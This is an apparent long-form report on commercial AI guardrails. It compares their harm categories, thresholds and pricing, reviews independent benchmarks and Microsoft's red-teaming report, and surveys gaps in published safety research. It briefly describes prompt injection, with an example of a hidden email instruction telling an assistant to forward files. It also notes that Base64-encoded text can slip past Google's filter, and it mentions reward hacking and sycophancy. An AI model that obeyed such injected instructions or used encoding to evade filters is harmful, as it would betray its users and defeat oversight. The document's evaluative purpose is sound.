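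The strict setting stops 200 more harmful messages than the loose one but also blocks 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 45 for every additional harmful message stopped. If each wrongly blocked message costs the company a dollar in support calls and lost sales, the strict setting pays for itself only if a harmful message that gets through costs the company more than about $45. A leaked account number probably costs more than that. Abuse directed at someone who isn't a customer probably costs the company nothing unless a journalist hears about it, however much it harms the recipient.

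The company paying for the filter bears most of the consequences of wrongly blocked messages, because its own users complain or leave. A missed harm affects the company only in some categories. It therefore has a reason to set filters loosely for harms to outsiders and strictly for harms to itself.

Google Cloud's sample configuration follows this pattern. It starts the filters for hate speech and harassment at the loosest setting and the filter for attacks on the model one step stricter. Google says the most sensitive setting may suit detecting attacks, but advises against it for general content because it would block too much harmless text. In its Gemini Enterprise product, however, Google recommends the loosest setting for attacks too, again to avoid false alarms.

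A strict filter can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity self-harm text is a message from someone who is struggling after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. At the strictest threshold, the filter would block that request. The low level of the hate category also includes text that defends an identity group. Microsoft says its default threshold for text is medium, so both kinds of message would normally get through. People whose requests for help are wrongly blocked may not complain, in which case the company won't see the harm.

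### Why fairness needs a different test

A guardrail checks one text at a time, whereas a fairness test compares outcomes across many people. The simplest fairness test subtracts one group's success rate from another's. If a model approves 60% of loan applicants from one group and 45% from another, the difference is 15 percentage points. Reading the refusal letters one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each letter may be polite and give a plausible reason.

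A difference in approval rates doesn't prove that a model is unfair, since the groups may differ in income or debt. A tester might therefore look only at people who would have repaid their loans and compare how often the model rejected members of each group. That requires data on repayment and on each applicant's group, and companies often lack one or both.

The tester also needs enough people in each group. If only 50 applicants come from the second group, the margin of error around its 45% approval rate is about 14 points in either direction, so the true rate could be almost as high as the first group's. With 1,000 applicants, the margin falls to about three points. Small groups are therefore the hardest to test, even when the tester has no commercial motive to ignore them.

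Fairlearn's developers say that nobody can fully remove bias from a system or guarantee that it is fair, because many of the causes lie in society. They aim to help people compare options and make trade-offs. This approach is probably right, but it is hard to sell because people may still have to discuss which group should bear more of the errors after a fairness test, whereas a guardrail gives an immediate verdict.

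Microsoft's paid product still uses the word "fairness" in the name of one of its four harm categories, "Hate and Fairness". The category covers text that attacks people or uses discriminatory language about them, but it doesn't measure whether a system treats groups differently. For images, the definition even includes pictures of employers passing over disabled job candidates. The filter would not flag a hiring tool that actually passed them over, as long as the tool's language wasn't hateful or discriminatory.

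Some companies still add to their fairness tools. In March 2025, the *Release Notes* for Oracle's Guardian AI package announced a feature that measures whether a language model produces more toxic text about one group than about another. It applies an ordinary toxicity score to many outputs and compares the results by group. A firm that already uses a guardrail could make a similar comparison using its records, if it kept them and knew which groups they concerned.

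### The categories on sale

The four products recognize similar kinds of harmful content. The table separates these from the other checks that each vendor offers.

| Product | Harmful content | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | Hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Attacks on the model, copied text and code, unsupported claims, agents that depart from their instructions |
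| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | Attacks on the model, personal data, banned topics and words, unsupported claims |
| Google Model Armor | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, dangerous content, child sexual abuse material | Attacks on the model, personal and financial data, malicious links, banned topics |
| OpenAI moderation | Harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content, violence, with subtypes that make 13 categories in all | None listed |

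Only Microsoft and OpenAI have a separate category for self-harm, although broader ones such as Google's "dangerous content" may catch some of it. None of the four scores unequal treatment.

The attacks on the model in the last column include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, an email might contain an invisible instruction for an assistant to forward the user's files. The other checks in that column mostly protect the business that buys the product. Its interests often match its users', because a chatbot that invents a refund policy or reveals a customer's address can harm the customer too.

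Sometimes a safety product benefits only the company that buys it. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* suggests using the word filter to block profanity and the names of competitors. Google Cloud gives the example of a support chatbot that refuses to compare its company's product with a rival's. A shopper who wanted that comparison is, if anything, worse off. The software that blocks hate speech also enforces any other rule the buyer writes, and the vendor doesn't need to decide whether the rule prevents a harm.

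Vendors have added new checks as the products they protect have changed, and they can go well beyond scoring offensive text when customers need it. Microsoft (2025) introduced guardrails for agents. Its product, now part of a package called Foundry Safety, can check the tools an agent tries to use as well as the words it writes. Microsoft says it can also apply these controls to agents that run outside its platform.

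Companies that sell computer security have also agreed to buy startups that help find weaknesses in AI systems or protect them from attack. Cisco announced in August 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence, Palo Alto Networks announced a deal for Protect AI in April 2025, and Check Point announced one for Lakera that September. The deals show what security firms expect their customers to pay for. They are weak evidence about demand for fairness testing, because a security firm would be unlikely to buy a fairness startup even if that startup were thriving.

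### Harms that no single message contains

Google Cloud says Model Armor inspects each prompt and response separately and keeps no record of the conversation. AWS lets developers leave the conversation history out of the check. This is good for privacy, but the filter then can't recognize a pattern across messages. A user might mention sleeping badly on Monday, quarrelling with a friend on Wednesday and giving away a pet on Saturday. Each message would get a low score, even though together they would worry a friend.

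Price also discourages longer memory. For a conversation of 50 messages with 300 characters each, checking every message alone uses 50 records at Microsoft's billing unit. Resubmitting the whole conversation after each new message uses 405, about eight times as many. A vendor could design a more efficient method, such as a running summary, but customers who compare products on price and speed have little reason to ask for it.

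Some harms develop too slowly to show up in a single conversation. A person who relies on a chatbot for company or work may change gradually over months, even if no single message is objectionable. A filter that stored every message would still need a way to distinguish harmful changes from ordinary ones, which would probably mean following the same people over time.

Safety products also miss effects on people who never use the AI system. An employer might use a model to summarize job applications, for example. The applicants would have no account with the vendor and no way to report an error, and they may not know a model was involved. The guardrail checks only the summary, so it can approve one that is polite but omits an applicant's best qualification.

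Copyright is an exception. Microsoft's service can detect song lyrics, articles, recipes and computer code that a model has copied from a known source. The owners of that material often have no connection to the vendor or its customers, but they can sue. The illustrators whom Microsoft's Ethics and Society team worried about had a different complaint, that a model could imitate their style without copying a particular picture. Imitation of style is harder to prove in court and harder to detect with software, so its omission fits both the critics' view that companies respond to legal risk and the view that they measure what is easy to measure.

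Technical limits also affect the harms that buyers care about. Model Armor doesn't decode text written in Base64, a common way of representing data as letters and numbers. Larger language models can often read Base64, so an attacker may be able to use it to get instructions past the filter. Customers would pay to close that gap, so a feature can be missing even when buyers want it.

### What Microsoft's red team found

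*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. The team started in 2018 by looking for security flaws and has increasingly tested for harmful content too. One of the paper's eight main lessons is that responsible AI harms are "pervasive but difficult to measure".

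A harmful response from a generative model is harder to assess than a traditional security flaw, which is usually reproducible and explainable, and whose severity is easy to judge. Generative models don't always give the same answer, so a tester who finds a harmful response may not know how often the prompt would produce it again. No one can look inside a complex model to see why it responded that way or which other prompts would have the same effect. People may also disagree about whether the response is harmful, and settling that takes a detailed policy.

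Testing an image generator for gender stereotypes can take a lot of work. In one operation, the red team gave a generator descriptions of people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning anyone's gender. It ran each description 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Every guardrail in the table would presumably pass a single picture of a male boss and a female secretary, because the stereotype is only visible across the full set of pictures.

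In another operation, testers held long conversations while playing people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended self-harm. The team is writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. It uses AI models to grade simple matters like hate speech or explicit content, but finds them less reliable in specialized fields such as medicine.

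Bullwinkel and colleagues also criticize the emphasis on attackers. They think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches an innocent user by accident than when somebody tricks the system into producing it, but most safety research assumes a hostile user. A filter that detects attacks on the model doesn't protect a person who asks an ordinary question and gets a dangerous answer, although a content filter may help.

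The report has no count of the harms the team found, so "pervasive" is a professional judgment. The team says it has seen these harms more often as companies put models into more products, but it was also looking for them more. It also defines them narrowly, mostly as illegal or harmful content such as hate speech and violence, the kind guardrails already score. If those harms are hard to measure, harms that develop slowly or affect some groups more than others are probably harder.

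OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its list of categories is about as narrow as those of its competitors' paid services. This supports the view that measurement, rather than commerce, determines much of what gets attention. A free service still helps sell the commercial platform it belongs to, but fees evidently aren't what keeps unequal outcomes off the list. Measurement and commerce can also reinforce each other, because buyers want a number they can use to compare filters, and harms that yield no such number are difficult to put in a contract.

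The concern doesn't have to disappear when staff move. Roman Lutz, one of Fairlearn's maintainers, also co-wrote the red teaming report, which includes bias in generated images as one of its five case studies. But the red team's job is only to find risks, and like other central teams, it depends on product teams to fix them.

### The case for selling safety tools

Few firms that build a chatbot have a philosopher, a red team or anyone whose job is responsible AI. A school district, a regional insurer or a shop with two programmers will never write its own hate-speech classifier. If it can add one for a few dollars, many people who would otherwise have had no protection get some. A central team at Microsoft can improve Microsoft's own products, and a tool that Microsoft sells can also improve those of thousands of other companies.

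The South Australian education department, for example, tested a chatbot called EdChat in schools with Microsoft's filter built in. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* quotes a department representative who called the service "a must-have" and said that the department couldn't have moved so fast without it. The article is promotional, and moving quickly doesn't show that the chatbot was safer. Still, a school that wants to use a chatbot is better off with a filter for self-harm than without one, and teachers' time is better spent on other work than on reading every exchange.

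Selling safety products also spreads improvements. AWS updates the models behind its filters automatically, so small and large customers get new versions on the same terms. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) reports that the company extended support to as many as 60 languages and improved the detection of misspelled words. A volunteer project probably couldn't pay for that work. Customers can also use the filters with models from other companies, including OpenAI and Google, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*. Microsoft uses Content Safety models in Bing and in its own OpenAI service, so it has its own reasons to want them to work.

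Vendors don't leave every decision to the buyer. Customers can't switch off Google's filter for child sexual abuse material. A large customer can set minimum protections for all its projects, so that one hurried team can't go below them. A vendor that cared only about pleasing buyers might not include these limits, though the law on child abuse material gives every vendor a strong reason to include the filter.

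Finally, buyers can add their own categories. Microsoft lets them train a new filter from examples, and AWS and Google let them describe topics to block. The case for this is that a vendor's short list is only a starting point, and a software company should not presume to define every harm for every profession. A hospital knows more about dangerous medical advice than Microsoft does, and a bank knows more about fraud.

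*ExpGuard*, by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the South Korean university KAIST and at KakaoBank, shows both the promise of this approach and the effort it takes. The researchers point out that a general filter may not flag a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in a valuation. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, and hiding one could mislead investors. To train a filter for finance, medicine and law, they collected 2,646 technical terms and built a set of nearly 59,000 labelled prompts, then had experts annotate 2,275 examples for testing. As a bank, KakaoBank had both the knowledge and a reason to help, and other firms can now use the code, data and model, which the team gave away.

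The two-programmer shop can't do this kind of work, and customers like it get the most value from the standard product. It will probably keep the vendor's categories and default settings. Its options are further limited by language, since Microsoft says its custom categories currently work well only in English.

Like the built-in categories, a custom category checks whether a piece of text belongs to a particular type, in this case one the buyer has described. A bank could use one to stop its assistant from giving illegal investment advice. But no set of examples would train the filter to detect that the assistant refused refunds more often to one group of customers, because each refusal would look just like the ones the bank intended.

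## Independent tests of commercial guardrails

Companies choosing a guardrail often have little information besides the vendor's own description. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tested the products and found that performance varied widely across languages, social groups and kinds of harm, and that some free models did better than the large vendors' services.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

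*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three authors sells guardrails, and the UK AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. Some systems were specialized guardrails. Others were general language models, such as GPT-5.2, which the researchers simply asked whether a text was harmful. The main test used 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones.

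The table shows three of the specialized systems. Qwen3Guard is a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shown here at its strict setting. Lakera Guard comes from the startup that Check Point agreed to buy in 2025.

| | Qwen3Guard | OpenAI moderation | Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught, of 1,100 | 1,044 | 815 | 986 |
| Recall | 94.9% | 74.1% | 89.6% |
| Harmless prompts flagged, of 300 | 0 | 7 | 61 |
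| False positive rate | 0.0% | 2.3% | 20.3% |
| Precision | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| Seconds per prompt | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that a filter catches. OpenAI's service caught about 815 of the 1,100, a recall of 74%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that a filter wrongly flags. OpenAI's service flagged 7 of 300, a rate of about 2%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. Of the 822 prompts it flagged, about 815 were harmful, a precision of 99%.

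Precision is this high partly because nearly four in five of the prompts were harmful. If one message in a thousand were harmful, as in the earlier comparison of strict and loose settings, precision would be about 3% for OpenAI's service and 0.4% for Lakera Guard. False alarms may also be more common in real use, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline prompts. Qwen3Guard had no false positives, but the test included only 300 harmless prompts, so its true false positive rate could be as high as 1.3%, or 13,000 wrongly blocked messages per million harmless ones.

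Many studies combine precision and recall into a single number, the F1 score, which is high only when both are high. A tool can score well on F1 and still raise many false alarms. The figures in the table give Lakera Guard an F1 of 92 out of 100 and OpenAI's service 85, although Lakera Guard flagged a fifth of the harmless prompts.

The best general models caught about as many harmful prompts as the best specialized guardrails, but the typical specialized system was about five times as fast. In the benchmark's previous version, general models did better than commercial guardrails, so the specialized systems seem to have caught up. Qwen3Guard cost about 13 cents per thousand prompts on a rented processor, and less than half a cent when it handled many prompts at once. AWS and Microsoft charge more, but a company that uses Qwen3Guard needs somebody to run the server.

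Benchmarks like this one are easy to distort by accident. In an early run, a small model from Mistral won by a wide margin. The researchers had used a version of another Mistral model to write some of the test prompts, and they suspected that the winner was detecting that model's style. After they used an unrelated model to reword those prompts, the winner's recall fell from 97% to 94%.

### Safety against usefulness

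Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that a guardrail can't become safer without blocking more harmless requests, degrading answers or slowing the system down. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, and they tested its products alongside its competitors'. Several of them had also created one of the test sets. The comparison is therefore not independent, but its figures for the large vendors illustrate the trade-off.

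On that set of harmful requests, AWS's Bedrock Guardrails got an F1 of 92, OpenAI's moderation service 84 and Microsoft's Azure filter 1. On a popular collection of harmless ChatGPT prompts, Azure and OpenAI scored nearly 100 and AWS only 11, which implies that AWS's product blocked more than nine in ten of them. A filter that blocks almost nothing will score almost perfectly on harmless prompts. The scores also depend on which checks the testers switched on and how strictly they set them, so a customer could get quite different results from the same products.

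Speed varied even more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well against attacks when it reasoned step by step before deciding, but it took about eight seconds per message, while Azure's filter took less than a tenth of a second.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Changing one filter's threshold does trade missed harms for false alarms. But in BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard caught more harmful prompts than either OpenAI's service or Lakera Guard, flagged fewer harmless ones and was faster than both. A vendor can improve all three measures by building a better classifier, and whether to pay for one is a business decision.

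The trade-off is most severe for products that detect attacks on a model. Waibl and colleagues tested such products on four sets of harmful prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, two of which came from other researchers. On average, Lakera Guard caught 95% of these prompts but flagged 82% of harmless requests written in a similar style. GPT-5.2 caught about 90% and flagged 16% of the harmless requests. They counted a flag as an error whenever the underlying request was harmless, but a bank might disagree, since it may be willing to block anything that looks like an attack.

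### Which harms the filters miss

Across the 24 systems in BELLS-O's main test, the average detection rate was about 90% for harm to minors, for physical violence, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was lowest for cheating, plagiarism and spam (66%), followed by hate speech (73%), scams and manipulation (74%) and invasions of privacy (76%).

OpenAI's moderation service caught 95% of the prompts about physical harm, but only 46% of those about privacy and 38% of those about scams and manipulation. OpenAI's harm taxonomy has a category for violence but none for privacy, which explains part of the difference. However, having a category doesn't guarantee good detection. Meta's free Llama Guard 4 has one for hate but caught only 42% of the hateful prompts.

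This ranking partly fits what critics of commercial safety work expect, because companies seldom suffer when their chatbots help students cheat. But the averages cover free models as well as paid services. People also agree more easily on what counts as a request for a nerve agent than on what counts as manipulation.

### Filters in Singapore

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, and a local university, tested 13 guardrails, five of them commercial, on the languages people use in Singapore. Their benchmark, RabakBench, has 1,341 texts in Singlish, a form of English that mixes in Malay, Tamil and Hokkien, each translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The texts came from local web forums and from AI models told to write examples that existing filters would get wrong. Three AI models labelled the texts by majority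 vote, after the researchers had compared several models' labels with those of six people on 50 examples.

Since every vendor has its own taxonomy, Chua and colleagues mapped them onto six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct. Google's "harassment", for example, became "insults". They dropped categories with no counterpart, such as intellectual property. The mapping is necessarily rough, so their main score measures only whether a filter flagged a text for any of the six. They also classed abuse about someone's sexuality as an insult rather than hate, because sexuality is not a protected trait in Singapore.

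The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The Singlish and Tamil scores for Google, Azure and OpenAI's moderation service come from a separate run of the benchmark, reported in *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025). Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google sister company.

| System | Singlish | Tamil | Average of four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (free model, Alibaba) | 79.0 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
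| gpt-oss-safeguard (free model, OpenAI) | 81.7 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 | 69.5 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 | 66.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (free model, Meta) | 60.5 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 (free model, Meta) | 54.8 | 46.8 | 51.4 |
| OpenAI moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 | 51.1 |
| Perspective | 37.8 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |

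About 77% of the texts are unsafe, so a filter that flagged all of them would get an F1 of 87, higher than any score in the table. The benchmark can therefore show that a filter misses nearly everything, as AWS's and OpenAI's did in Tamil, but it can't reliably rank the top systems. The comparison may also favor Google, because the researchers found some of their difficult examples by trying them on five filters, including OpenAI's, AWS's and Microsoft's but not Google's.

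Misconduct was the most common kind of harm in the benchmark and among the hardest to detect. No system scored above 41 on illegal activity in Singlish, and Azure, which has no category for such activity, scored 2.

Some of the labels are debatable. Chua and colleagues criticize filters for treating a Singlish phrase about jumping onto the train tracks, which people commonly use to express frustration, as a serious sign of self-harm. Yet their instructions to the labelling models give a sentence containing that phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts, the milder of two levels of self-harm. If the researchers find the phrase hard to classify, a vendor on another continent is unlikely to do better.

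Several of the same people built LionGuard 2, a small filter that the Singapore government now uses. An OpenAI model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a tiny classifier then scores those numbers. Training the classifier took only about 26,000 texts and about a minute on an ordinary processor. LionGuard 2 scored 88 in Singlish, far above the large vendors' filters, although AWS did better on two of four general English tests. Tan and colleagues found that local data contributed most to its performance. The classifier averaged 80 when trained only on Singaporean comments and 45 when trained only on public English datasets. LionGuard 2 had an advantage on RabakBench because the same three AI models had labelled both its training data and the benchmark.

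### Whose speech gets flagged

Filters also make different mistakes about different people. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five moderation services with about five million queries: OpenAI's, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language service, Perspective, and Azure Content Moderator, the predecessor of Azure AI Content Safety. The services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", to predict hate speech, so they wrongly flagged posts that argued against hate, reclaimed slurs, and other content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed hateful messages that used coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

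Both errors can harm the same person. For example, a gay teenager might see a filter delete a friendly post about being gay but leave up a veiled insult. Some of the services used models from 2023, so newer models may behave differently.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in four pretraining filters, which remove text before a model learns from it, and in three free guardrails: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and the research model MD-Judge. The data came from about 100,000 English web documents.

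| Share of sentences flagged | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of men | 19% | 31% | 42% |
| Mentions of women | 30% | 43% | 57% |
| Mentions of cisgender people | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Mentions of transgender people | 38% | 48% | 68% |
| Mentions of Western Europe | 7% | 27% | 38% |
| Mentions of Central America | 96% | 66% | 99% |

One of the pretraining filters, a list of sexual words, showed the same gaps between men and women and between cisgender and transgender people. The other three filters mostly did not, and a list of slurs flagged transgender people slightly less often than cisgender people.

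The figures cover only sentences that at least one pretraining filter had already flagged. This matters most for Central America, because the list of sexual words had flagged 99% of the sentences that mention it, and many of these may come from pornographic or escort sites. The guardrails could be reacting to the sexual content rather than to the region. The study doesn't separate the two, so it shows that text about some groups is removed more often, but not that mentioning the group is the cause.

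Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91% of what the guardrails flagged. One pretraining filter had flagged a description of how to examine a wart, and a student pointed out that removing it would deprive people with warts of useful health information. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and they asked the students whether to remove a document rather than whether it was harmful, so the 91% is not a false alarm rate for ordinary use.

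The audit also shows how much a maker's taxonomy determines what a guardrail flags. Among about 257,000 sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged, over two-thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy. Its categories come from Meta's usage policy. Qwen3Guard's most frequent categories were non-violent illegal acts and politically sensitive topics, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's verdicts concerned toxicity and the way text represents groups. None of the four pretraining filters was designed to detect privacy or copyright problems, so text with those problems would normally have stayed in the training data.

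### Demand, data and difficulty

The weak results in Tamil could reflect low demand, scarce data or technical difficulty. For AWS, product decisions are part of the explanation, since Tan and colleagues list Tamil as a language its guardrail did not support. Tamil has tens of millions of speakers, but a vendor is more likely to base its decision on how many customers ask for the language.

Tamil was LionGuard 2's weakest language on RabakBench, even though GovTech had no sales to consider. Adding machine-translated Tamil to the training data made the results worse. The test is also less trustworthy in Tamil, because reviewers gave Chua and colleagues' Tamil translations 2.5 out of 5, compared with about 4 for Chinese and Malay.

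Difficulty can't fully explain OpenAI's result, however. LionGuard 2 scored 67 in Tamil with the help of an OpenAI model, while OpenAI's own moderation service scored 7. OpenAI evidently had technology that could handle Tamil but had not used it in its free filter.

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Rerunning RabakBench could show how much AWS's extension to as many as 60 languages has helped. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, scored 77 in Tamil, although it had the advantage of working from the benchmark's category definitions. Meta's Llama Guard rose from 47 to 74 between versions 3 and 4. That gain is less convincing because version 4 did worse on hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm when Chua and colleagues scored each separately, so it may simply flag more texts.

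The two strongest systems in RabakBench's results are free models from companies that sell many other products, so a company's best safety work doesn't always go into its ready-made service. Google's results show the opposite pattern, with its paid Model Armor averaging 70 and its free guardrail model, ShieldGemma, averaging 32.

Commercial pressure is a weaker explanation for the errors about social groups. MD-Judge, a research model, flagged women and transgender people more often, just as the companies' models did. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier studies that found similar faults in freely available research classifiers, which had been trained on data where the names of some groups often appear alongside abuse. Commercial pressure may still affect how long such faults last, if few of the people affected complain.

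## What companies publish and leave out of their safety research

AI companies publish much more research on how their models behave in the laboratory than on what happens once people use them. University researchers publish almost as little on many of the same subjects, even though they have no product to protect. Critics of commercial safety work argue that a company gains little by documenting the faults of a product it sells, but that would not explain the shortage of university research.

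### Sorting 9,439 papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared generative AI research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). The team belongs to the AI Disclosures Project, which wants companies to give outside researchers data on AI systems in use, so a finding that companies neglect research on such systems suits its argument.

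The researchers started with OpenAlex, an open database of research, and searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They included research blog posts but left out system cards, the documents that describe how companies tested a new model. This gave them 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025.

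To find the safety research, they kept papers that contained at least one word from a list that included "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "trust", which removed about half. An OpenAI language model then read the remaining titles and abstracts and rejected about two-thirds of the papers as not really about safety or reliability. That left 1,178. The model also put each paper into exactly one of eight categories:

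- alignment
- testing and evaluation
- ethics and bias
- interpretability and transparency
- privacy and security
- policy and governance
- the safety of AI agents
- post-deployment risks, such as addictive or manipulative products

Strauss and colleagues don't report comparing these labels with human ones. Assigning each paper to only one category also affects the results. A paper that tests a chatbot for racial bias could go under testing or ethics, and if companies started to present the same work as a benchmark, their bias research would appear to shrink. A similar problem affected papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. Several were classified under alignment, so the researchers had to search for that subject separately by keyword.

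AI papers often have dozens of authors from several institutions, so the study divides the credit among them, a method called fractional authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. A third author at Stanford adds a quarter to Stanford's total, and a fourth at a university outside the study adds nothing. A paper with one Google author among fifty therefore counts as only a fiftieth of a Google paper, but the person who led the project gets no more credit than anyone else.

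The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which both grew quickly. Post-deployment risks and policy remained low priorities. The companies published very little on the safety of agents, even as they began to sell them. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities, and the companies' share of attention to it declined. Microsoft's red team was still publishing on gender stereotypes in generated images in 2025, however, so Strauss and colleagues' claim that only academics now study ethics and bias is too strong.

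### A larger share for safety

If commerce simply pushed safety aside, companies should devote less of their research to it than universities do. They devote more.

| Way of counting | Companies: safety papers | Universities: safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Each paper counts as one | 383 of 2,157 (18%) | 795 of 6,104 (13%) |
| Adjusted for authorship | 255 of 1,272 (20%) | 438 of 3,140 (14%) |

In a footnote, Strauss and colleagues give lower adjusted figures, 16% and 12%, apparently because they divide by different totals. The companies lead by at least four percentage points in each version.

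Critics can reply that much of this research also improves the product. The study's definition of alignment includes making a system "functional, helpful, and harmless", and customers would pay for the first two even if nobody cared about safety. Alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products successful. The companies' lead therefore shows that commercial labs publish plenty of work labeled as safety research, but not that they would continue it if it stopped improving their models.

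### Papers on what happens after release

The study's best-known result is that only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' deal with high-stakes uses and risks of deployed AI. The researchers got these figures by searching titles and abstracts for keywords on eight subjects. The table gives their counts, adjusted for authorship, and converts them into papers per thousand.

| Subject | Companies | Universities | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers |
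|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Audits, model cards and testing standards | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addictive features | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

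Medicine and misinformation account for the whole difference between the companies' 4% and the universities' 6%. The other six subjects make up about 3.5% of the companies' papers and 3.2% of the universities'. Some of these universities have medical schools, which probably explains part of their lead in medicine. The share of papers on hallucinations and coding errors is twice as high at the companies. Critics would expect this, because customers notice when a model invents a fact or breaks their software.

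Neither group published a paper on addiction to chatbots or on people forming relationships with them. Only four papers in the collection are about moderation and filtering, although guardrails were by then an established product. Two of those four are about reviewing adverts on Google.

The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, and most of the other 96% have nothing to do with safety. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the researchers' own summary, incorrectly states that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs stop at pre-deployment concerns.

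Strauss and colleagues also report what percentage of the papers on each subject count as safety research, from 18% for finance to 94% for copyright, and these percentages allow a fairer estimate. If they are the same for companies and universities, the eight subjects make up roughly 12% of the companies' safety papers and 19% of the universities'. The companies' share is still smaller, but neither group ignores these subjects as thoroughly as the summary suggests.

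The keywords are also crude. The medical search used "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", but apparently not "patient" or "diagnosis". The search for behavioral risks included "addictive" and "persuasion" but not "loneliness" or "companion". It also caught "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well without doing its task, though researchers mostly study that before release.

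Strauss and colleagues used two AI models to classify the papers on testing and evaluation. By that classification, 15% to 35% of the papers dealt substantively with post-deployment issues. The proportion was about the same for company and university papers.

### Harms in model documentation

Strauss and colleagues mostly left out the system cards, technical reports and blog posts that companies also publish about their models. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched these documents for keywords on 14 kinds of harm. They read each match to check that the word had the relevant meaning, since "bias", for example, is often a purely technical term. The search covered 29 versions, released from 2022 to 2025, of seven model families: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek.

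The result is a grid of harms by company and year. The two researchers, both at the University of Copenhagen, ran a similar search on papers from the main machine learning and language technology conferences.

| Area of harm | Company documentation, 2022–2025 | Place among conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and hate speech | A main concern from the beginning | One of the two largest areas |
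| False or misleading information | Widely considered, especially factual errors | One of the two largest areas |
| Malicious use | Considered early, with more on cyberattacks and weapons in the last two years | Third |
| Violent, sexual or illegal content | Considered early | Fourth |
| Harm to thinking skills and mental health | Clearly neglected | Last, with 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 |

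Chalkidis and Søgaard find discrimination as prominent as ever, whereas Strauss and colleagues found company research on bias fading. Both findings can be right, because the studies measure different things. If a developer stopped writing papers about bias but still reported a bias score in every system card, only Chalkidis and Søgaard would count those scores. They also treat a harm as considered if a developer's document includes a discussion of it, a test for it or a stated intention to reduce it, so one sentence can be enough. Their category combines unfair treatment with hate speech, so a company that tested only for slurs would still count as considering discrimination.

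Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, help to reconcile the results, because they measured how much detail developers gave. They scored the reports that came out with 186 models on a scale from 0 to 3. A vague mention of a harm earned 1, a result with little explanation of the method earned 2, and a full account earned 3. Averaging their quarterly scores by the number of models gives these yearly figures:

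| Subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, first three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
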